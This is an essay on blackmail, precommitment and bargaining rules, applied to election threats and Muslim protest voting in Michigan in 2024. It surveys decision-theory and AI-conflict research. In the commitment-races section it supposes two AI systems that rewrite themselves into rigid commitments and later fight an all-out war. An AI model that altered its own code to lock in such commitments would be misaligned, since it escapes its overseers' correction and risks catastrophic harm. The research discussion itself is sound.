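A participant in a discussion of precommitment doubted that any abstract argument could show that people can always protect themselves from blackmail by committing in advance. The same argument, with the roles swapped, would show that a blackmailer can always protect himself from refusal. If voters say they will refuse whatever the threatener does, so he may as well stay silent, he can answer that he will carry out the threat whatever they do, so they may as well yield.

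The same participant guessed that two extremely capable reasoners would recognize the symmetry and look for a compromise, since neither wants a threat to be made and refused. But if only one of them could threaten the other, he feared they might settle on blackmail half the time, with the victim always giving in. In the standard case, the voters would lose 5 on average under this compromise. He was writing about superintelligent machines in isolation and did not apply the guess to people.

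Yudkowsky's view implies that refusing a threat differs from making one. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, and if so, she should not make herself responsive to threats. Voters who refuse are doing what they would have done anyway, whereas the threatener plans an uprising that he would never plan against voters who could not respond. On this view, voters do not need to commit themselves before the threatener does, because they were never going to respond to threats.

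This reply depends on the baseline. A candidate could also try to behave like a rock, by acting like a bomb that explodes unless its owner wins the election. The bomb's behaviour does not depend on anyone's policy, and voters who respond sensibly to it give its owner 5. Advice to do at least as well as a rock therefore favours the voters only if the baseline is what each side would do if it could not influence the other. On that baseline, the voters would vote for the rival and the candidate would accept defeat.

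The game of Chicken has no such baseline. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each can regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, and if both refuse to give in to threats, they crash. The same can happen in an election if the candidate sincerely believes his opponents are stealing it. By his baseline, he is the rightful winner, his uprising is a defence and his opponents are the ones making demands. Both sides could then follow Yudkowsky's advice not to give in to threats and end up at war.

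### Races to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. A voter who follows CDT is a coward in this sense.

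Such agents want to commit themselves early. In Chicken, a driver wins if she throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees her do it in time. If both drivers do this at once, neither can avoid the crash. Kokotajlo adds that the advantage goes to whoever makes a commitment that the other party learns about before making its own, which need not be the commitment made earlier in time.

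Haste is dangerous because agents who hurry know less about each other. They would be better off if they all waited, but each is afraid of being second. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. Years later they meet, disagree about what is fair and fight an all-out war. Voters and a candidate might likewise vow to resist fraud before agreeing on what counts as fraud.

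In the standard case, the voters need to be surer than the threatener that they are first before it makes sense to bind themselves. Suppose each side can bind itself without seeing whether the other already has, and a side that has not bound itself will adapt to one that has. If the threatener binds himself, he gains 5 if he is first and loses 20 if the voters have already bound themselves to refuse, so he needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that he is first. The voters save 10 if they are first but lose an extra 990 if he has already bound himself, so they need to be more than 99 per cent sure.

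These thresholds give the threatener an advantage, since he can act on much weaker information, but they don't rule out catastrophe. A candidate who is 90 per cent sure of being first expects to gain 2.5 by binding himself, and voters who are 99.5 per cent sure of being first expect to gain about 5 by doing the same. If neither has noticed the other, both can reasonably bind themselves, and the catastrophe follows.

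Voters and candidates have some protection because people cannot rewrite their own minds. Kokotajlo worries about machines partly because they could make a devastating commitment by changing their code. By contrast, he recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He also resolved to become updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it. A candidate can still commit himself by giving irrevocable orders to a militia, but millions of voters casting secret ballots have no comparable way to commit themselves.

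One proposed solution is to avoid thinking about what the other side will do before making one's own commitment. A candidate might avoid reading opinion polls, for example, so that he can't be deterred by learning that the voters would refuse to yield. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this idea. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster. In the standard case, ignoring the other side makes a collision more likely, because a threatener who doesn't know that the voters will refuse has no reason to stay silent.

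Another suggestion is a waiting period, during which each side announces its commitment and can still withdraw it after seeing the other's. This would help if both sides feared a collision. But a candidate who expected to win by going first would have no reason to wait, and nobody could make him wait if he already commanded an army.

### Bargaining rules that resist threats

One could look for a fair settlement that both sides would accept, instead of asking who commits first. But some rules for dividing gains reward people who can do harm. Under the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, for example, a player can improve her share by inventing a more harmful weapon. The random-order surplus extraction (ROSE) value is meant to remove this reward.

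In the simplest case, Bob can choose any act, while Alice can only pay him. Left alone, he would choose an act that gives him $41. Another act would give them more in total, so she pays him enough to end up with $41.01 if he chooses it. Under the ROSE value, she ignores anything he might do merely to hurt her, because he would not do it if she could not respond.

When both parties can act, the rule averages two cases. In each case, one party can fix a policy first, and the other responds in its own interest. The parties can also pay each other to reach the outcome with the largest total payoff, which in the election is a peaceful victory for the rival. The calculation for the table above is as follows.

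1. If the threatener has the initiative, he can insist on always threatening, which is worth 5 to him. The voters pay him 5 to give this up, and the rival wins peacefully.
2. If the voters have the initiative, they refuse. He stays silent, and nobody pays anything.
3. On average, he gains 2.5 and they lose 2.5.

Voters therefore lose a quarter of what they would lose by yielding, and the result would be the same even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse. Under the CoCo value, the threatener gets 7.5, more than he would get by winning the election.

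A weapon has no effect on the ROSE value only if it would do the same harm whatever the other party did. A threat that depends on the other party's choice still benefits the threatener, but the size of the benefit depends on what he can gain, not on how much damage he can do. A candidate would therefore still have reason to raise a militia if it cost him less than 2.5.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides can measure their payoffs on a common scale and pay each other. In an election, an amnesty or seats in the cabinet could roughly substitute for payments, and the rival could negotiate them on the voters' behalf. But the threatener has no reason to settle for 2.5 if he expects the voters to give him 5, so the rule works only if he already believes they won't.

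### Commitments that depend on the other side's

If AI systems could read each other's source code, they could make more precise commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023) extends this idea to players who have secrets. In its main example, one country offers to divide a territory with another without knowing whether the other's army is strong, and too small an offer may lead to war. The second country could let inspectors in to show its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The paper therefore allows each player to reveal its secrets only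 if the other has already committed itself not to exploit them.

This could help in elections like those Ellman and Wantchekon studied, where voters do worse because only the strong party knows what it will tolerate. But a party that let inspectors examine its militia would also show the government where to find the weapons. The party might agree to inspection if the government were bound not to seize the weapons and to choose a policy the party could accept.

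But such commitments do not solve the voters' main problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a result that identifies every payoff the players could receive in equilibrium. Roughly, any outcome they could jointly produce can be stable if each player gets at least as much as they could secure while the others punished them. In the table above, the threatener can always secure 0 by staying silent, and the voters can always limit their loss to 10 by yielding. Peace and extortion both meet these conditions. So does a coin toss between them, in which the threatener gains 2.5 on average and the voters lose 5.

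DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that players would still need to coordinate on one of several outcomes. They also say the necessary transparency is "not possessed by contemporary human institutions or AI systems". An electorate is even less transparent than an AI system, because it has no source code and its members vote in secret.

### Making a failed threat less harmful

The remaining proposals accept that threats will sometimes fail and try to reduce the damage when they do. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent should adopt a new goal for threateners to target. His example is Alice, who cares above all about staying alive. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer who would have threatened to kill her now threatens to make the sphere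 instead, and she survives if he carries out the threat.

In an election, voters would have a surrogate goal if they dreaded the demolition of a particular statue as much as a civil war. If the threatener targeted the statue and they refused to elect him, nobody would die. They might still elect him to save it, because, as Baumann emphasizes, a surrogate goal does not prevent extortion. It only makes the threat less harmful by the agent's original values if someone carries it out.

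Baumann thinks a surrogate should leave threats about as attractive as before. The statue fails this condition if it is easy to demolish. Suppose the threatener loses 1 by demolishing it, compared with 20 from an uprising. He would then threaten the statue if he thought the voters were more than about 17 per cent likely to yield, whereas he would threaten an uprising only if he thought they were more than 80 per cent likely to. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as an obstacle, because each side may not know how the two threats compare for the other.

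If different groups in an electorate adopted different surrogate goals, the threatener might prefer to threaten an uprising, because that would frighten everyone at once. People also cannot simply decide to dread losing a statue. Baumann suggests that angry reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might count as surrogate goals, although he calls this debatable and doubts that anyone chose them for that purpose. The designer of an AI system has more control over how it responds to threats. Researchers have trained agents based on language models to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats, and this worked better than written instructions alone.

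According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 and later developed a more general, formal version, which he and Vincent Conitzer called a *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would have used without it. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring anyone to agree on what is fair.

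Suppose the threatener and the voters agreed that he would call a general strike whenever he would otherwise have started an uprising. He would lose 15 from the strike instead of 20 from an uprising, and the voters would lose 100 instead of 1,000. If there were a 2 per cent chance that he would make the threat and they would refuse to yield, their average loss from conflict would fall from 20 to 2, and his from 0.4 to 0.3.

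Both sides gain from the agreement only if they behave as though an uprising were still at stake. Voters who expected only a strike would be more willing to refuse. A threatener who foresaw this would expect to win less often and might reject the agreement. The owner of an AI agent could instruct it to bargain as if nothing had changed, but nobody can instruct an electorate to do so.

DiGiovanni also warns that people or AI systems may lock in commitments that rule out these improvements before anyone proposes them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study versions that rely on promises others can verify afterwards, and show that it can be computationally hard to determine whether an improvement exists. Voters could easily verify the promise in this example, since they would see whether the candidate called a strike or started a war. But if he started a war,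 they would need someone strong enough to punish him.

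## Voters who threaten a candidate, and refusal by degrees

In the standard case, a candidate threatens the voters. The Muslims in Michigan who backed Donald Trump in 2024 to punish Kamala Harris over Israel were instead threatening a candidate. They also thought she was offering them too little, which is a different complaint from being threatened. Voters who should refuse a threat outright may do better to refuse a poor offer only some of the time.

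### A bloc with nowhere else to go

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten begins with the voters' grievance that the Democrats have little reason to listen to a group that always votes for them. These voters hoped that if Harris lost, even to a stronger supporter of Israel, the Democrats would work harder for their votes next time.

Alexander objects that Trump would then profit from his own hostility, since the group punishes Harris rather than Trump because only she might respond. If groups generally behaved this way, a candidate would benefit from becoming completely hostile to any group he was unlikely to win over. Nobody in it would try to influence him, and he would gain whenever it punished his rival. Alexander concludes that whatever the voters do should leave Harris better off than Trump. One reader of Astral Codex Ten added that Trump had offered the group less than Harris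 had, so by its own reasoning he deserved the greater punishment.

In Alexander's first solution, each voter rolls a die and votes for Harris on 1 to 4 and for Trump on 5 or 6. The group tells Harris that all of them will vote for her if she does what they want on Palestine. More generally, voters could set their odds by how much of their ideal platform each candidate offers. If Harris offers twice as much as Trump, they would vote for her with a probability of two in three.

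He then argued against his own idea. Threatening to vote for Trump with a probability of one-third is weaker than threatening to vote for him outright, and seems equivalent to an outright threat from a group one-third the size. The arithmetic supports this. If 900 voters each vote for Trump with a probability of one-third and otherwise for Harris, she gets about 600 votes and he gets about 300. Satisfying them would raise her lead from 300 to 900, a gain of 600. If all 900 were going to vote for Trump, satisfying them would turn a deficit of 900 into a lead of 900, a gain of 1,800, which is three times as much.

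A group might accept this loss of influence if the candidate ignored extortion but bargained with people who treated her fairly. Alexander doubted that Harris drew this distinction.

### The Ultimatum Game

Yudkowsky, whom Alexander consulted, compared Harris to the proposer in the Ultimatum Game. The proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A responder who follows CDT accepts any positive sum, so the proposer offers as little as possible. By the same reasoning, Harris should offer Muslims a policy barely better than Trump's, and they should accept it. But according to Alexander, proposers usually offer about $5, and responders usually reject offers much lower than that.

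A responder could reject anything below $5. Proposers who foresaw this would offer $5. But if a proposer thought $4 was fair, perhaps because he had done more of the work, both players would get nothing.

Yudkowsky's rule avoids much of this waste. The responder always accepts $5, accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, $3 with a probability slightly below 5/7, and so on. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so he expects slightly less than $5 (5/6 of $6). In the table below, "slightly" means one percentage point for each dollar the offer is below $5.

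| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 82.3% | $4.94 | $3.29 |
| $3 | 69.4% | $4.86 | $2.08 |
| $2 | 59.5% | $4.76 | $1.19 |
| $1 | 51.6% | $4.64 | $0.52 |

A proposer who knows the rule cannot gain by underpaying, and one who makes an honest mistake still usually gets a deal. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit losses when people disagree about fairness, not to punish greed. He sets aside the harder case of a proposer who makes low offers to find out which responders will tolerate them.

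Once the responder has received an offer of $4, she loses $4 by rejecting it. The benefit of the rule comes from proposers who foresee it and offer $5, just as the benefit of refusing blackmail comes from deterring threats. Several readers replied that no new decision theory is needed, because elections recur and a group that refuses a bad offer now will get better ones later. This is a good reply for a bloc that expects to bargain with the same party for decades. The theories disagree only about one-time offers from someone who can predict the response.

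### Votes in place of dollars

To apply the rule to votes, the bloc needs some idea of a fair offer. Yudkowsky's rough guess is that a fair policy on Israel would lose Harris half as much support among other voters as the Muslim bloc's votes would bring her. Suppose the whole bloc would add 2 percentage points to her chance of winning. A fair concession would then lower her chance by 1 point among other voters, for a net gain of 1 point. If she concedes less, he suggests, the bloc could vote for her at a rate that gives her, for example, twice what she gave up.

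| What the concession costs her | Share of the bloc that votes for her | What she gains from the bloc | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 points | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Nothing | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

Harris does best by making the fair offer. But this scheme is much harsher than Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum Game, under which a proposer who underpays does only slightly worse than one who pays fairly. To be equally mild, the bloc would have to give her just under 75 per cent of its votes for half the concession, and just under 50 per cent for none. Voters unsure what is fair would have reason to prefer the milder version.

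Yudkowsky concedes that his sketch measures outcomes only by Harris's chances of winning, without comparing the policy's value to her with its value to Muslim voters. It also leaves out voters on the other side. Alexander points out that Harris cannot keep half the gain from Muslim votes and half the gain from pro-Israel votes, because the two groups want opposite policies. He expects fair bargaining to produce a policy somewhere between the two, depending on the size of each group and how many of its members would vote for her anyway.

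*Cooperative Oracles* develops an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea mathematically. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. People with different ideas of fairness can then bargain, but the mathematics does not determine whose idea is right.

No one has derived the rule for the Ultimatum Game from the first principles of LDT either, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He adds that CDT also cannot derive Nash equilibrium from first principles, because each player has to assume that the other is already playing an equilibrium strategy. This may answer a defender of CDT, but voters still have only a promising rule of thumb, without proof that following it is rational.

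### Staying home, pairing votes and voting for the rival

By the rock test, a bloc that votes for Trump to punish Harris is making a threat. Yudkowsky thinks a bloc that withholds its votes is merely refusing a bad deal. Muslims who wanted to show that they do turn out could pair their votes, one for Harris and one for Trump, so that they cancel out.

On this view, a bloc should be judged by its total vote, since individual ballots can be misleading. Alexander's 900 dice-rollers cast 600 votes for Harris and 300 for Trump. The Trump votes cancel 300 of the Harris votes, leaving Harris 300 ahead. The bloc is therefore withholding votes, even though a third of its members vote for Trump. It would be making a threat only if it gave more votes to Trump than to Harris.

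But a threat and a refusal can have the same effect on the result. If 500 of Harris's supporters vote for Trump, the margin shifts against her by 1,000 votes, the same as if 1,000 stay home. Yudkowsky would still have her ignore the 500 and bargain with the 1,000. But the 1,000 may also be risking a worse result to influence her, as his critics said about abstention.

Pairing also has practical problems. Neither member of a pair can check how the other voted, and the party sees only one more vote on each side. One reader doubted that people willing to bargain with their votes would trust each other enough to pair up on a large scale.

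Yudkowsky accepts that threats can work on someone who reasons badly. He suspects that a proposer who offers $1 in the Ultimatum Game would hand over all $10 to a responder with a doomsday bomb. If Harris reasoned this badly, an outright threat might have achieved more than a measured refusal. But if the voters had misjudged her and she had stood firm, they would have had to help elect Trump or admit they were bluffing.

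Alexander wrote that Harris had shown no sign of knowing these voters existed, and that this could be a good strategy. But her party knew about them. Cappelletti and Householder (2024) report in *Trump breaks Republican losing streak in nation’s largest majority-Arab city* that local leaders spent months warning senior Democrats that Arab Americans would turn against them.

### Yielding some of the time

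The voters in the standard case could also yield some of the time, instead of always or never. The threatener gains from a threat only if they are more than 80 per cent likely to yield. If he knew they would yield 79 per cent of the time, he would stay silent. If he threatened them anyway, they would probably still avoid the catastrophe.

The last column of the table shows how many threats a policy can attract, for every 100 that voters who always yield would face, before it becomes worse than always yielding.

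| Chance that voters yield | Threatener's average payoff from a threat | Voters' average loss when threatened | Threats they can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50% | −7.5 | 505 | 2 |
| 79% | −0.25 | 217.9 | 4.6 |

Voters who yield 79 per cent of the time can therefore tolerate over four times as many mistaken threats as voters who never yield, but they would probably face many more. The threatener loses only 0.25 on average by threatening them, and he would have to tell a 79 per cent chance of yielding from an 81 per cent chance, which no real candidate could do. The voters would also need to know his payoffs to find the right percentage. If they yield less often, both sides have more room for error, but each mistaken threat is more dangerous.

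The voters also could not carry out this policy by each making a separate random draw. If each of his opponents yielded with a probability of 79 per cent, about 79 per cent of them would yield, and he would almost certainly win. They would need a single random draw that bound everyone, and would have to follow the result even if it meant accepting a catastrophe. Separate draws work better for a bloc bargaining with Harris, because she does not know how close the election will be, and each extra vote makes her slightly more likely to win.

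### What the rest of the coalition would do

Alexander also argues that if Harris rewarded one group for conspicuously betraying her, every other group would betray her too. She might give in at the last moment, too late for anyone else to organize, but he thinks this would make her look weak. A sensible candidate would therefore do nothing, and the protesters would end up with no voice in the party and a higher chance of a Republican victory.

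He suggests seeing the protest as a defection against the rest of the Democratic coalition, since all its members would like to put their own cause first. The protesters, he argues, had their chance to change the party's policy in the primary and lost. A reader answered that 2024 had no competitive primary, because the strongest potential challengers did not run against Biden.

If every group withheld votes only when it got less than a fair share, a candidate could meet fair demands without inviting threats from everyone else. But each group has a reason to exaggerate what it is owed, and if several do so at once, she loses votes from all of them.

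Finally, Alexander doubts that parties ignore captive blocs. Teachers' unions always support the Democrats, and the Democrats work hard to please them. Perhaps parties reward loyalty enough to make up for the influence that loyal groups lose, in which case Muslims in Michigan should organize and not make the threat. But another reader noted that small organized groups get most of what they want through donations, lobbying and expertise, whichever party is in power. The unions may owe their influence to these resources rather than their loyalty, so their success is limited evidence about a group whose main asset is its votes.

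### Third-party votes as bargaining

A disaffected Democrat who votes for a third party has the same effect on the contest between the main parties as one who stays home, but the parties can more easily tell what she wants. One of Alexander's readers thought Muslims could have best shown their strength by voting for Jill Stein of the Green Party, because an unusually high vote for her would have been easy to attribute to them.

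*A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* develops this argument. People who stay home look apathetic, and people who vote for the lesser evil seem to approve of its policies. A vote for a minor party avoids both misunderstandings. It also slightly reduces the winner's share of the vote, and so the mandate he can claim.

The paper models a captive bloc as a game with three players. Party needs the votes of both Radical and Moderate to win, but can adopt only one group's policy.

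| Outcome | Radical | Moderate | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins with Radical's policy | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Party wins with Moderate's policy | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Party loses | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Moderate would rather see Party lose than win with Radical's policy, so Party believes Moderate's threat to leave. Radical prefers even Moderate's policy to defeat, so Party can count on Radical's vote. The paper argues that Radical should sometimes defect to get a better bargain. Under John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximizes the product of the two groups' gains over no deal, Party would adopt Radical's policy 7/30 of the time. This would raise Radical's average payoff by 1.4 per election. Radical loses 2 when it defects, so it would recover its loss after two elections if Party gave in after one defeat.

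Moderate is giving a warning in this game, because it really would rather lose. Radical's position is closer to a threat, although Yudkowsky would presumably say that Radical is refusing a bad deal if it only stays home. But Party loses without Radical's votes, so staying home defeats it just as surely as voting for its rival.

The paper also relies on a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which 20 players can cheat one another. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Anyone who catches the cheat may give up 2 points to make him lose 9. Cheating became rare at first, but players who left the punishing to others did better, so punishment died out and cheating returned. Cheating stayed rare only when players could also punish those who had failed to punish a cheat. A protesting bloc has the same difficulty, because members benefit from a frightened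 party whether or not they join the protest, and the secret ballot hides those who don't.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu doubts that third-party votes give a party much reason to respond. Winning over a Green gains the Democrats one vote, but winning over a Republican also takes one from their rival. The paper replies that both main parties compete for voters in the centre, which makes those voters hard to win.

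It also gives two historical examples. Shigeo Hirano studied how members of Congress voted when the Populist Party was strong in the 1890s. He found that the party's electoral threat had no apparent effect by itself, but had a significant one where Populists also mobilized and educated voters. In 1992, Ross Perot won 19 per cent of the presidential vote. Republicans took up some of his main themes in their 1994 programme, and two-thirds of his voters supported Republican candidates that year. Hirano's finding supports Alexander's advice to organize at least as much as it supports protest voting. Perot's voters were evidently willing to move to the Republicans, so their example is less informative about a captive bloc.

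### The case for the lesser evil

In *The logic of voting for a lesser evil*, written for The Volokh Conspiracy during the 2016 campaign, the law professor Ilya Somin imagines an election between Queen Cersei from *Game of Thrones*, who would kill many innocent people, and Sauron from *The Lord of the Rings*, who would kill far more and enslave the rest. If someone who would otherwise have voted for Cersei casts a protest vote for the wizard Gandalf, Sauron becomes more likely to win. Somin argues that voting for Cersei does not make the voter guilty of Cersei's crimes, since the voter did not create the choice and is trying to prevent worse crimes.

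Defenders of protest voting sometimes reply that one vote almost never decides an election, but always adds to a third party's total. Somin thinks this reply is weaker than it seems. There is an exact point at which one more vote changes the winner, but nobody will notice if the Libertarian gets 5.00000001 per cent instead of 5.

This is a good argument against an isolated protest vote but a weaker one against a bloc, since a party may well notice thousands of missing votes. Somin also takes the candidates and their platforms as given, as a follower of CDT would on election day. Voters who judge voting policies would ask what the parties would have offered if they had expected a protest.

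A protest vote is safest where one party is sure to win. One of Alexander's readers votes against the dominant party in a one-sided state, hoping to worry it long before it loses. The reader thinks voters should do this less often when the race is closer. That advice would not have suited a bloc in Michigan, which was a swing state.

In *Voters' moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism* (2025), Mráz argues that voters have a strong duty to support the lesser evil when democracy needs rescuing. The duty applies only if the danger is serious and imminent, their votes are effective and necessary to prevent it, and the moral burden on them is not excessive. Mráz accepts that it is unfair if the same people have to compromise their principles in one election after another, but thinks the unfairness does not cancel the duty. When no rescue is needed, it may entitle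 them to abstain or cast a protest vote.

If voters accept this duty, they lose bargaining power when the rival is most dangerous. Their own party then has less reason to offer them anything, and may benefit from a worse rival.

Letting voters rank the candidates, which Wodak favours in *The Expressive Case Against Plurality Rule*, would relieve some of the pressure. Officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer each of that candidate's votes to the voter's next choice, until someone has a majority. In Ireland's 1990 presidential election, Mary Robinson trailed Brian Lenihan by 38.9 per cent to 43.8 per cent on first preferences. She won because about three-quarters of the votes transferred from the eliminated third candidate went to her.

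Under this system, a Muslim voter could have ranked Stein first and Harris second to show dissatisfaction without helping Trump. But Harris would still have received the vote in the end, so the bloc would have remained captive. To put real pressure on Harris, the bloc's members would have had to leave her off their ballots.

### How Michigan voted

Trump won Michigan by 80,106 votes, according to the totals in Akashic's *Donald Trump carried Michigan R+1.4*. He also won Dearborn, where nearly half the residents are of Arab descent. No Republican presidential candidate had carried the city since 2000. Deadline Detroit compares the city's results with those of 2020.

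The best evidence about Muslims in particular is a poll by the Council on American-Islamic Relations, an advocacy group, which texted registered Muslim voters on election day and the day after. Wisconsin Muslim Journal published the poll's results, including those for 502 voters in Michigan, and Star-Telegram gives the national figures for 2020.

| Voters | Biden or Harris | Trump | Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
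| Dearborn, 2020 | 68.8% | 29.9% | – |
| Dearborn, 2024 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| Muslims nationally, 2020 | 69% | 17% | – |
| Muslims nationally, 2024 | 20% | 21% | 53% |
| Muslims in Michigan, 2024 | 14% | 22% | 59% |

If the poll is right, most Muslims in Michigan refused Harris without supporting Trump. Out of every 100, 59 voted for Stein, 22 for Trump and 14 for Harris, leaving Trump 8 votes ahead of Harris. By Yudkowsky's standard, the bloc mainly withheld its votes and made only a small net threat. But people who answer text messages from an advocacy group may not be typical, and Trump's gain of over 12 points in Dearborn suggests a larger move towards him. Dearborn's totals include many people who are neither Arab nor Muslim. Harris received only 23 per cent in the city's mainly Arab areas, according to The Arab American News.

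Some of Trump's supporters were clearly carrying out a threat. "We were not bluffing when we drew a red line," Samraa Luqman said at a press conference reported in ClickOnDetroit's *Donald Trump wins Dearborn in 2024 presidential election* (2024). Others seem to have simply preferred him. They told Cappelletti and Householder that Trump had at least come to Dearborn and listened, or had promised to end the war. The city's voters do not seem to have abandoned the Democrats altogether, since Dearborn Blog's *Dearborn's 2024 Vote* (2025) describes steady support for them in the other contests on the ballot.

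Harris received over 20,000 fewer votes than Biden had in Dearborn, Dearborn Heights and Hamtramck, and Trump gained about 8,000. Without these changes, his lead in Michigan would have been smaller by about 28,000 votes, or roughly a third, so these three cities did not decide the state. However, Muslims and Arab Americans also live elsewhere in Michigan.

The bloc did not get what it wanted by making the threat before the election. Harris softened her language about the war but, according to Cappelletti and Householder, proposed no concrete policy that differed from the administration's. She may have refused to reward a threat, expected to lose more votes by changing her policy, or thought the voters would come back to her in the end.

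The protesters' larger hope was that the Democrats would treat them better afterwards. The party's later position on Israel would not prove whether the protest had worked. If the party moved towards the protesters, the reason might be that the war had changed the minds of other Democratic voters too, or that the party had just lost, since losing parties often change their policies. If it didn't move, it might still have moved further away without the protest. Hirano could compare the votes of many members of Congress, but the 2024 presidential election is a single case, and nobody can observe how the Democrats would have behaved if Dearborn had stayed loyal.
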